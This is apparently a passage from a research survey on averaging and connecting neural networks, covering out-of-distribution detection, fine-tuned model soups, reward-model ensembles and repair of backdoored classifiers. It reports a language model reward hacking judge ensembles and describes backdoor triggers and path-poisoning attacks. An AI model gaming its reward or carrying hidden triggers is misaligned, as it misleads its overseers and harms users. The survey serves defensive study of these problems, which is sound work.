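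Here too, a larger single network can beat an ensemble of smaller ones, but it does not do so consistently. Fang and colleagues compared three small networks with one network of about the same total size. On ImageNet with the Energy detector, three DenseNet-121s let through 49.7% of the iNaturalist images, compared with 57.1% for one ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the result depended strongly on the type of unfamiliar image. Three ResNet-18s let through 66.0% of pictures of house numbers, compared with 25.4% for one Wide ResNet, but the ensemble did slightly better on photographs of places, at 42.1% against 44.9%. Since the networks differ in design as well as number, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of combining networks.

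### Building disagreement into one trained network

Networks that agree on familiar data may disagree elsewhere. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) produces such networks from a single trained network, without training each one. It randomly changes the weights of one hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer to undo the effect on familiar images.

Let h(x) be the hidden layer's output for image x, and let h̃(x) be its output after the random change. The next layer originally computes Wh(x) + b. The method looks for new weights W′ and b′ that minimise

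Σ ‖W′h̃(x) + b′ − (Wh(x) + b)‖² + λ(‖W′ − W‖² + ‖b′ − b‖²),

where the sum runs over a set of training images. The first part makes the next layer produce nearly the same output as before. The second keeps its weights close to the originals. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no gradient training and no labels. Repeating it with other random changes gives more members, and the ensemble averages their predictions.

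Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the training data, and a hidden unit that outputs x₁. One random change makes the unit compute x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is 1.5 times its old value on the training data, so the next layer multiplies it by 2/3. Another change makes it compute x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is half its old value, so the next layer doubles it. Ignoring the small penalty, both corrected networks match the original whenever the inputs are equal. For the new input (1, 0), however, the original outputs 1, the first ensemble member 0.67 and the second 2. This disagreement is a sign that the training data didn't determine how the network should treat the two inputs separately.

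The correction produces no disagreement if an unfamiliar image changes the hidden layer in a way that is predictable from the training images. Quint therefore does not claim that every kind of shift makes the ensemble less certain. The paper does not report the check used by Abe and colleagues, which would be useful here. It would test whether the members disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones about which they are equally uncertain.

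On CIFAR-10, Quint compared an ensemble of 50 corrected ResNet-18s with a deep ensemble of five. The table also includes SWAG, which samples networks around an averaged network. "Similar" images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and "distant" ones include images of digits, textures and places. The last two columns are false positive rates (%), averaged over three repetitions.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Similar images | Distant images |
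|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 95.37 | 44.71 | 22.09 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 96.56 | 40.39 | 19.49 |
| Perturb and Correct, 50 members | 95.59 | 33.08 | 18.15 |

Perturb and Correct detected unfamiliar images better than the deep ensemble did, especially images similar to CIFAR-10. Its advantage looks smaller when measured by the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds. On the similar images, it scored 91.55 against the deep ensemble's 91.10. The deep ensemble was still about one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 itself.

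The method saves training time but not running time. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and building the 50 members took at most about 100 more. Training five independent networks would take around 40,000 seconds. But every new image has to go through 50 members instead of five. Quint measured almost the same running time for 50 corrected networks as for 50 independent ones, but did not report how well an independent ensemble of that size detects unfamiliar images.

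A good score from a single network can work even better. Quint also applied the method to an ImageNet transformer with 86.6 million weights. On distant images, the correction raised the area under the ROC curve from 84.4 with the random changes alone to 87.9. But the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of familiar images, reached 92.6 with one unmodified network. It also did better on similar images, with 78.8 against 76.5. That experiment did not include a deep ensemble.

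No experiment in the paper includes a curve ensemble. Besides SWAG, the most similar method in it is subspace inference, which samples networks in a few directions of weight space. Quint tested it on 11 simulated robots, where each model had to predict how the robot would move. The models learned from skilled behaviour and then had to recognise random actions as unfamiliar. Among six methods, subspace inference had an average rank of 5.1, compared with 2.6 for deep ensembles and 1.3 for Perturb and Correct. Some results were unstable, which the averages don't show. On the humanoid robot, where guessing would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, Perturb and Correct scored 0.84 in the main comparison but 0.34 in a separate set of runs.

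## When does averaging fine-tuned models help on shifted data?

Developers now often build a classifier by fine-tuning, or further training, a large pretrained network on data for one task. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on the task but can lower it on shifted data. In 2021 and 2022, researchers proposed three ways of averaging weights to produce a single network that performs better on shifted data. None of these methods involves training a curve, because loss is often already low along the straight lines between fine-tuned networks.

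### Why a straight line is often enough

Frankle and colleagues had found that two networks stay connected if they share the early part of their training, and fine-tuned networks share a long pretraining phase. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained pairs of image classifiers on photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays, starting some pairs from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. On photographs, the fine-tuned networks ended 193 apart in weight space, and the randomly initialized ones ended 815 apart. Accuracy held up along the straight line between fine-tuned networks but dropped between randomly initialized ones, even when they had started from the same random weights.

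On X-rays the two distances were much closer, at 200 and 255, so distance alone does not explain the barrier. The early-layer features of two fine-tuned X-ray networks were also similar, scoring 0.82 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for two networks trained from random weights. A given weight therefore probably has much the same role in both fine-tuned networks, so averaging its two values still makes sense. But the fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes, which limits what combining them can correct.

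Averaging fine-tuned networks also moves them back towards the pretrained one. Each network fine-tuned on photographs was a distance of about 165 from the pretrained weights. If two such networks are 193 apart, their midpoint is about 133 from the pretrained weights.

### Halfway back to the pretrained network

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, move back towards the pretrained network deliberately. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, with the weights after it, θ₁:

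θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

This requires a pretrained network that can already do the task. Most of the experiments use CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that makes the best caption. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a large CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and of the average with α = 0.5.

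| Test images | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| Sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| Objects in varied scenes | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

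The averaged network beat both the pretrained and the fine-tuned network on every test set. It scored only 0.6 points higher than the fine-tuned network on ImageNet but 8.3 points higher on the shifted sets, so it has the effective robustness that Abe and colleagues did not find in ordinary deep ensembles. Much of that robustness comes from pretraining, since 4.8 of the 8.3 points restore what fine-tuning had lost. The other 3.5 are a gain over the pretrained network.

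Averaging a fine-tuned network with its pretrained version can help even when the pretrained version is weak. On satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, CLIP was less than 30% accurate before fine-tuning. Averaging it with the fine-tuned network improved on the fine-tuned network alone by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 points on the wildlife photographs.

WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave results within 0.3 points on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on shifted data, so a developer with only ImageNet data could not have known which would do better on shifted data. Averaging removed the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data. Setting α to 0.5 worked nearly as well as choosing α by looking at the test results. Choosing it that way raised the mean on the shifted sets only from 76.9%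 to 77.4%.

To see why averaging works, Wortsman and colleagues studied a simpler case in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer. Averaging the weights is then exactly equivalent to averaging the class scores. The gap between the top two scores was larger for the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and for the pretrained one on shifted images. So when the two disagreed, the averaged model's prediction tended to match that of the classifier better suited to the data.

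### Soups of many fine-tuned models

Developers usually fine-tune a network many times with different settings, keep the one with the best validation accuracy and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average the networks from such a search instead. A uniform soup is the plain average of them all. A greedy soup leaves out networks that do harm:

1. Rank the networks by accuracy on validation data.
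2. Start with the best one.
3. Add the next network to the average, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
4. Repeat step 3 for the rest of the list.

The researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times. The greedy soup included five of the 72 models. The table gives accuracy (%), and the last column is the mean over the same five shifted sets.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
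|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best network | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Ensemble of all networks | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup was the most accurate of these on shifted data but slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the best single network. The greedy ensemble had the highest accuracy on ImageNet but was less accurate than either soup on shifted data. Choosing members by their ImageNet accuracy seems to improve accuracy on ImageNet but reduce it somewhat on other data.

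A much larger image transformer gave similar results. The greedy soup combined 14 of 58 fine-tuned networks and reached 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% on the shifted sets, compared with 90.72% and 84.38% for the network with the best validation accuracy. A greedy ensemble matched the soup on ImageNet but averaged only 84.33% on the shifted sets, although it has to run every member on each image.

A uniform soup may fail if it includes networks fine-tuned with a high learning rate, which can put them in different basins. On four text tasks, the greedy soup improved two language models by 0 to 1.4 points, but those tests used ordinary rather than shifted data. A soup can come close to an ensemble's accuracy without giving equally reliable confidence. Soups did not improve calibration the way ensembles did, even when 20 networks differed only in their random seeds.

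### Averaging more varied runs

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain when such averages should help. For squared error and M networks that come from the same kind of training run, the expected error of the averaged network is

bias² + (1/M) × variance + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + O(Δ²).

The bias is how far the typical prediction of such networks is from the truth. The variance is how much one network's prediction differs from the typical one, and the covariance is how far two networks deviate in the same direction. The last term is the error from treating the averaged network as an ensemble. That approximation is accurate only to first order, so the error grows with the squared distance Δ between the networks and their average.

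Suppose the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.10, so a single network has an expected error of 0.14. Averaging 20 similar networks with a covariance of 0.08 lowers the error only to 0.121, while averaging 20 networks that vary more, with a covariance of 0.02, lowers it to 0.064. Adding more networks cannot bring the error below 0.04, because averaging leaves the bias unchanged.

Ramé and colleagues therefore average networks from separate fine-tuning runs instead of checkpoints from one run. Their method, DiWA, varies the learning rate, the image alterations and other settings within a moderate range. They tested it on DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets, each with several domains such as photographs, clip art and product pictures. The networks train on all domains but one and are tested on the remaining one. The table gives accuracy (%) for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

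| Method | Office and home objects | Wildlife cameras | Mean of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 69.4 | 50.4 | 65.6 |
| Average along one run | 71.5 | 51.4 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 71.7 | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 72.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 72.8 | 51.9 | 68.0 |

Averaging along a single run provided 1.5 points of the improvement. Using 20 separate runs added 0.5 points, and using 60 added another 0.4. The additional diversity helps, but the gain is modest for the amount of training unless the runs are already available from a search for good settings.

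All the runs in these experiments also started from the same classifier layer, which the researchers had first trained with the rest of the network fixed. When the runs started from different classifier layers or used extreme settings, the average could be worse than its members. Within those limits, more varied runs gave better averages. On one domain of the Office-Home dataset, averaging 20 networks trained with three different objectives gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 67.3% when all used the standard objective.

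Ramé and colleagues also argue that flatness does not explain the gains. SAM, which seeks flat regions directly, did worse than weight averaging on unfamiliar domains. Combining the two helps on ordinary data but did not help on those domains. This is another reason to doubt that flatness alone made Calatrava and colleagues' curves better on blurred images.

The formula also predicts when averaging will fail. Averaging can reduce variance, which rises when the test images look unlike the training images, but it cannot reduce the bias that rises when the relation between images and labels changes. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this failure on coloured handwritten digits, where a colour that indicates one label in training indicates another at test time.

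### How different cues cancel out

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the WiSE-FT average of a pretrained and a fine-tuned network correctly classified many shifted images that both networks got wrong. They attribute this to the networks relying on different spurious features, which are cues that match the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

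Suppose that in the training pictures dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are dotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One network uses an animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. Given a picture of a brown dog on grass, the first network scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it predicts cow. The second scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it predicts camel. Averaging the scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined prediction is dog, because both networks give dog a positive score and only one does so for each wrong answer.

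Lin and colleagues turn this into a probability calculation. In one example, a network chooses among three classes using two reliable features and three cues. Each feature or cue adds one point to the class it indicates, and the network chooses the class with the most points. On shifted data, each cue independently indicates the true class with probability 0.4 and each of the two wrong classes with probability 0.3.

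The true class always has two points from the reliable features. It loses outright only if all three cues indicate the same wrong class, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3³ = 0.054. It ties if two cues indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, which has a probability of 6 × 0.3³ = 0.162. If half the ties are resolved incorrectly, the total error is 0.054 + 0.081 = 0.135, or 13.5%.

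Averaging this network with another that uses two other reliable features and three other cues reduces the error to 2.7%, because the true class starts with four points and a wrong class needs at least four of the six cues to tie. If the second network had used the same three cues as the first, each cue would count twice and the error would still be 13.5%. When the networks share one reliable feature and one cue, the error is about 5.4% for an ensemble and 5.2% for averaged weights.

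The small difference between 5.4% and 5.2% suggests one reason why soups may beat ensembles on shifted data. In the simplified network Lin and colleagues analyse, a feature that both networks use counts twice as much as an unshared one in an ensemble and four times as much after weight averaging. This helps if the shared features are mostly reliable, but makes a shared misleading cue more harmful.

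The researchers tested the main idea on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of each patch matched the digit. At test time, each patch took a random colour with probability 0.8. A single network was 49.3% accurate, an ensemble of two 56.0% and an ensemble of sixteen 64.9%. When all the patches had the same colour, so that there was only one cue, accuracy was 27.9% for one network and 27.8% for an ensemble of sixteen. The ensembles averaged the predictions of networks that started from different random weights, so the experiment supports the explanation based on cues but does not test weight averaging.

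The calculation also assumes that cues fail independently and that reliable features never fail. Real shifts may break many cues at once, as when a change from photographs to sketches removes colour, texture and background. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) still describes it as unclear why averaging weights combines models so effectively.

The explanation led to a practical improvement. Dilution works best if neither network is much more confident than the other, but fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident on shifted images. On the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, one fine-tuned CLIP model was 37% accurate but had an average confidence of over 70%. Before averaging, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with blended images and softened labels, two standard ways to reduce overconfidence. Mean accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, while ImageNet accuracy hardly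 changed. Scaling down the weights of the original fine-tuned network worked nearly as well, which suggests that lower confidence was the main reason for the gain.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can end up in different basins. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied many copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but some had learned a shortcut and tended to answer yes whenever the two sentences contained the same words. By that rule, "The dog scared the cat" would imply "The cat scared the dog".

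A diagnostic test called HANS contains sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. The researchers compared the five best and five worst models on this test. Loss stayed low along straight lines between two of the best models and between two of the worst. Lines between a good model and a bad one often had loss barriers, even though the researchers measured loss on ordinary data, on which both groups did well.

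Juneja and colleagues then grouped the models using only this ordinary loss. They measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models, because a comparison with the endpoints alone can miss a bump when the loss dips elsewhere. A model's position relative to the two resulting groups predicted its HANS accuracy with a correlation of strength 0.67, compared with 0.24 for the sharpness of its minimum. On a paraphrase recognition task, the correlation was 0.64. Longer training did not generally move models out of the weaker group. Some near the boundary moved towards the better group, but those near the centre became more firmly separated from it.

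This is a problem for greedy soups. If the model with the best validation accuracy relies on word overlap, averaging it with a model that generalises better may lower validation accuracy because of the barrier between them. The procedure would then reject the model that could have helped. Averaging only the shortcut models is not dependable either, since it lowered their loss on HANS but did not consistently raise their accuracy.

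The random seed set both the order of the data and the starting weights of the classifier layer, so these runs cannot separate the two effects. DiWA also had trouble when the classifier layers started with different weights, and giving the text models the same starting layer might have kept more of them in the same group. The groups also differed slightly in ordinary accuracy, so the shortcut was not the only difference between them.

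### What a barrier reveals about features

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the loss of both unaffected. For example, a model that ignores backgrounds is not similar to one that relies on them. They conjecture that if no low-loss straight line connects two trained models, even after reordering hidden units, the models are mechanistically dissimilar.

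Researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class. They trained some networks on images with the box and others on images without it. A trained quadratic curve could connect a network that relied on the box with one that ignored it, but a straight line could not. Networks along the curve kept their accuracy on the data used to train the curve, but their accuracy changed when the researchers moved or removed the box. A low-loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the networks on it will behave alike on shifted data.

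Fine-tuning on clean data may also fail to stop a network from relying on a cue. In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images, 60% of which contained a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives the accuracy (%) of this network and of one fine-tuned with their own method. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class that the box indicates, so lower accuracy is better.

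| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the true class | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Different picture, box unchanged | 83.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network performed well on clean images but still relied on the box when one was present. With small and medium learning rates, such networks generally stayed connected to the original by a straight line. The new method pushes the network away from the original by keeping the loss high at random points on that line. It also trains the network to have similar internal features with and without the box. This almost removed the reliance on the box in CIFAR-10 but was less effective on CIFAR-100.

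These results do not rule out Lin and colleagues' explanation, which requires networks to be connected, so that their weights can be averaged, and different, so that averaging dilutes their cues. In their conjecture, Lubana and colleagues do not claim that connected networks must rely on the same features, and they point out that linear models can always be averaged whatever features they use. Their evidence also comes mostly from artificial cues that are very easy to learn. Networks in one basin can therefore differ enough to improve an average, but they may still share a cue from pretraining that averaging will not remove.

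### Language and reward models

By 2025, researchers were applying these methods to language models, though often for purposes other than handling shifted data. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late checkpoints from fine-tuning, following WiSE-FT. The late checkpoint is more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, while the early one gives more varied answers. After fine-tuning on general reasoning problems, the averaged model was more likely to find at least one correct answer in several attempts at AIME24, a mathematics competition. This is some evidence that averaging helps on a new set of problems, although the main aim was to get more varied answers.

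*Souper-Model* (Bachrach, 2025) chooses models that are strong in different categories of a benchmark and averages them with unequal weights. The averaged model had the best result at the time on a leaderboard for function calling, which tests whether a model can use software tools correctly. Because the method uses the benchmark's categories to choose the models, the score is weak evidence of how well the averaged model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

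Greedy selection needs a large enough validation set, which *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes that developers with only a few examples per class rarely have. Its method instead averages the outputs of several small added modules, then rewrites them as one larger module. The larger module gives exactly the same result as the ensemble, so the small modules do not need to share a basin.

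Reward models are a harder test. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, often as a substitute for human judgement. As the language model learns to get higher scores, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, so training itself causes a distribution shift. The language model may then exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

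*UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work that made reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data by averaging the weights of models trained under different conditions. *Merge and Guide* (2025) studies related models that predict reward to steer text generation. A single model with averaged weights usually did about as well as an ensemble of the originals, though it was better in one comparison on summaries and slightly worse in one on humour. These comparisons measured how well the models balanced several goals, not whether they resisted reward hacking.

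Most of the evidence on reward hacking concerns averaged scores rather than averaged weights. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if n reward models have no common bias, training a language model on their average score brings it closer to the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves the bound on the remaining gap. But if they all score the same wrong answers too highly, some of the gap remains however many are averaged.

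An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this kind of failure. Four language models from different developers, including the model being trained, judged answers to school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average of their scores. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising, so using judges with different developers and pretraining did not prevent reward hacking.

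According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds are more robust than those that differ only in fine-tuning, though all members still share some failures. Separately pretrained models therefore offer more useful diversity, but a plain average of their weights will usually fail because they lack a shared starting point.

One can test whether fine-tuned models share a basin by checking whether their average is at least about as accurate as the individual models on held-out data. Checking whether the models make different errors under shift requires some labelled shifted data. The hardest condition to check is that the models do not all rely on the same misleading cue, because such a cue still works on ordinary test data. Tests like HANS and the misplaced boxes can reveal the cue, but only if someone already suspects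 it.

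## Can a connecting path repair tampered models or resist adversarial inputs?

Connecting paths can remove some backdoors, but they don't protect against adversarial inputs unless the path is trained on such inputs. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and a downloaded network may contain one. The network classifies ordinary images normally but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't reveal the backdoor. With an adversarial input, the attacker changes only the input, not the network.

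### Repairing a backdoored network

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, start with two suspect networks and a small set of images the user trusts. They train a quadratic Bezier curve between the two networks on these images for 100 epochs, then use one network from the curve. In the main tests, both endpoint networks had learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on at least 98% of images in both endpoint networks.

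The table compares the curve with fine-tuning a suspect network on the same clean images. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate, which is the percentage of triggered images that get the attacker's answer. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Network and data | Clean images used | Point on the curve | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88 / 1.1 | 84 / 1.5 |
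| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63 / 2.5 | 46 / 2.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 87 / 0.6 | 85 / 0.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77 / 2.3 | 83 / 20 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 2,500 | 96 / 2.5 | 96 / 14 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 89 / 4.3 | 89 / 63 |

With 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removes the backdoor almost as well as the curve does, and the curve is a few points more accurate. The curve helps much more on SVHN, where fine-tuning on 250 images leaves the trigger working 63% of the time. Fine-tuning also depends heavily on the learning rate. In one test with 1,000 images, a low rate preserved accuracy but left attack success at about 40%. The user would not have known this, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger.

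The same problem makes it hard to choose a point on the curve. The results above are for t = 0.1 with the VGG and t = 0.2 with the ResNets, but Zhao and colleagues report t = 0.7 for a VGG on SVHN. They suggest moving along the curve until clean accuracy is 6 percentage points below the endpoint's, or 10 points below if the user can measure it only on the small trusted set. The CIFAR-10 VGG endpoints were 85% and 87% accurate, so a user following the 6-point rule would aim for about 80%, not the 88% in the table.

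### Why the backdoor disappears between the endpoints

At t = 0.1, the weights on a quadratic Bezier curve are 0.81w₁ + 0.18θ + 0.01w₂, so the network is still mostly the first tampered one. But training optimizes θ on clean images alone, so the loss preserves the weights' combined effect on those images but not necessarily their response to the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether any change to the weights would repair a tampered network by adding random noise to one 1,000 times. The noisy networks generally had low clean accuracy and high attack success. A user is therefore unlikely to find a repaired network by chance, but the test is a weak comparison with the curve because the noise was as large as the difference between the two endpoints, far larger than the change at t = 0.1. A damaged network that gives the attacker's answer to almost every image would also have low clean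 accuracy and high attack success.

They also compared input gradients, which show how the loss changes with each pixel. Models along the curve had gradients closer to the endpoints' gradients on clean images than on triggered ones. This fits the explanation that the curve preserves only the behaviour it was trained on, though it doesn't show which weights carried the backdoor.

An attacker who expects this repair can try to poison the whole path. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by training a curve and both its endpoints on poisoned data, then releasing only the endpoints. When the defender trained a new curve on 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.27 had 90% accuracy and 3.8% attack success. The attack shortened the safe part of the curve, which ran from about t = 0.25 to 0.75 instead of 0.1 to 0.9. Fine-tuning did nearly as well here, with 88% accuracy and 4.1% attack success.

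### Repairing injected weight errors

An attacker with access to a deployed network's memory can also change its weights directly. Zhao and colleagues altered two CIFAR-10 networks so that they misclassified four chosen images but kept their answers on 996 others. This lowered accuracy from 88% to 78% in one network and from 86% to 75% in the other.

A curve trained on only 50 clean images removed all four errors and had 88% accuracy at t = 0.1, while fine-tuning removed them with 82% accuracy. On SVHN, fine-tuning left one of the four errors in several tests, while the curve left none. With only four target images, each remaining error counts as 25% attack success, so these tests are better evidence of how much accuracy each method preserves than of how reliably it removes errors. The curve removed the errors even when the attacker had tampered with a whole path before releasing its endpoints.

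### When there is only one suspect network

Most users have only one suspect network, so Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean data and connecting the original to it. In their test, the copy had been fine-tuned on 2,000 images and no longer responded to the trigger. A curve trained on 250 images lost the backdoor by t = 0.25, but the network there was less accurate than the copy, so the user would have done better to keep the copy.

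*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the one-network version on newer backdoors, using 5% of the clean training data. The table shows attack success (%) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the training images were poisoned. BadNet adds a small visible mark, Blended lays a faint pattern over the whole image, SSBA adds a different invisible pattern to each image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. LC poisons images without changing their labels. The fine-tuning column uses sharpness-aware minimisation, and the last column shows the paper's own method.

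| Backdoor | No repair | Curve | Fine-tuning | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 88.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Blended | 99.6 | 99.0 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 92.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WaNet | 85.5 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| LC | 98.3 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 2.4 |

The curve worked against BadNet, the type of backdoor in the 2020 experiments, but hardly affected three of the others. Its success also depended on the network. With a VGG-19, BadNet still succeeded 55.2% of the time after repair, but a backdoor whose trigger varies with the image succeeded only 5.4% of the time, compared with 95.5% on the ResNet-18. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, even BadNet still succeeded more than 99% of the time after repair.

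Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to the position of the second endpoint. Light fine-tuning can leave it in the same basin as the tampered network, where the loss is low for both clean and triggered images. Training a curve between them then does not push it out of the region where the trigger works. These tests did not include the original two-network repair, whose endpoints come from separate training runs, so they don't show whether it would also fail on newer backdoors.

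### Moving the second endpoint to another basin

The two-stage method of Peng and colleagues creates a distant endpoint from the tampered network itself:

1. Copy the network and reorder the copy's hidden units so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy still has the backdoor.
2. Train a curve between the original and the copy on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4.
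3. Reorder this network's units to match the original's again, train a second curve between the two, and take the network at t = 0.4.
4. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat from step 1, for three rounds in total.

The first curve has to cross between basins and is trained only on clean images, so the loss on triggered images rises. Clean accuracy also falls, but the second curve recovers much of it.

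This brought attack success below 15% for every backdoor tested on ordinary classifiers. It usually reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 9 on the ImageNet subset. Training six curves for 200 epochs each on 5% of the data is equivalent to about 60 passes through the full training set.

The two-stage method also worked on image encoders, which turn images into features for classifiers. On a backdoored CLIP encoder, it reduced attack success to at most 1.5% on every task, while the ordinary curve left it above 96%.

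Peng and colleagues prove that mismatching the units raises an upper limit on the average loss along the curve. The actual loss on triggered images need not rise, and the limit for clean images rises too, so the main evidence for the method is experimental. In some of the experiments, an attacker uses Wortsman and colleagues' method to train a whole curve of backdoored networks before releasing one endpoint. Attack success after repair was still below 10% in these tests on ordinary classifiers. However, that attacker prepared for one reordering of the units, and the defender can end up with another.

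A repair that lowers attack success may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined networks repaired by several existing methods and found error barriers on the straight lines back to the backdoored originals, which meant the repaired networks had left the original basin. They were still close enough to the backdoored networks to be vulnerable to a further attack, and moving them farther away along the path made them more resistant. This suggests that defenders should test whether a backdoor can return, as well as whether it works immediately after repair.

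Averaging the weights of downloaded models may not remove a backdoor. According to *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a merged model can inherit a backdoor from one of its source models, and the backdoor is hard to remove by editing the weights without harming normal performance.

### The barrier in adversarial loss

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant by training it on adversarial versions of its training images, recomputed as the network changes. Zhao and colleagues used clean images to train a curve connecting an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to an adversarially trained one. The loss on clean images had no barrier along the curve. They then attacked nine networks between the endpoints with adversarial images made for each network, and the loss on those images rose to a clear peak.

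The interior networks on a curve between two adversarially trained networks were also easier to attack than the endpoints, despite having similar ordinary loss. Training a curve on clean images can remove both a backdoor and adversarial robustness for much the same reason, since neither affects the loss being minimised.

The adversarial loss along the curves closely followed the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change δ to an image x,

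L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g contains the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels and H its second derivatives. If g points in the direction of greatest curvature, λ, the worst change of length ε adds about

ε‖g‖ + ½ε²λ

to the loss. With a slope of 2 and ε = 0.1, the increase is 0.25 when λ is 10 and 0.70 when λ is 100. This curvature concerns changes to the image, not to the weights.

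Zhao and colleagues try to prove the link by assuming that the ordinary loss is constant along the path. They infer that the slopes are constant too, so only the curvature can explain changes in adversarial loss. But the slopes are constant only if the loss is constant for all nearby images as well as for x. In that case the curvature and the adversarial loss would also be constant, and there could be no barrier. The correlation is therefore an experimental finding that the proof does not explain.

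### Training the path on adversarial inputs

Zhao and colleagues trained the curve on adversarial images, which removed the barrier between two adversarially trained networks and between two ordinary ones. The barrier remained between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, though a robust path of some other shape could still connect them.

Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, use such a curve to combine resistance to different kinds of attack. An attack may be limited by the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), the Euclidean size of the change (ℓ2), or the sum of the absolute pixel changes (ℓ1). A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was 49.0% accurate under them, but only 29.7% under ℓ2 attacks and 16.6% under ℓ1 attacks.

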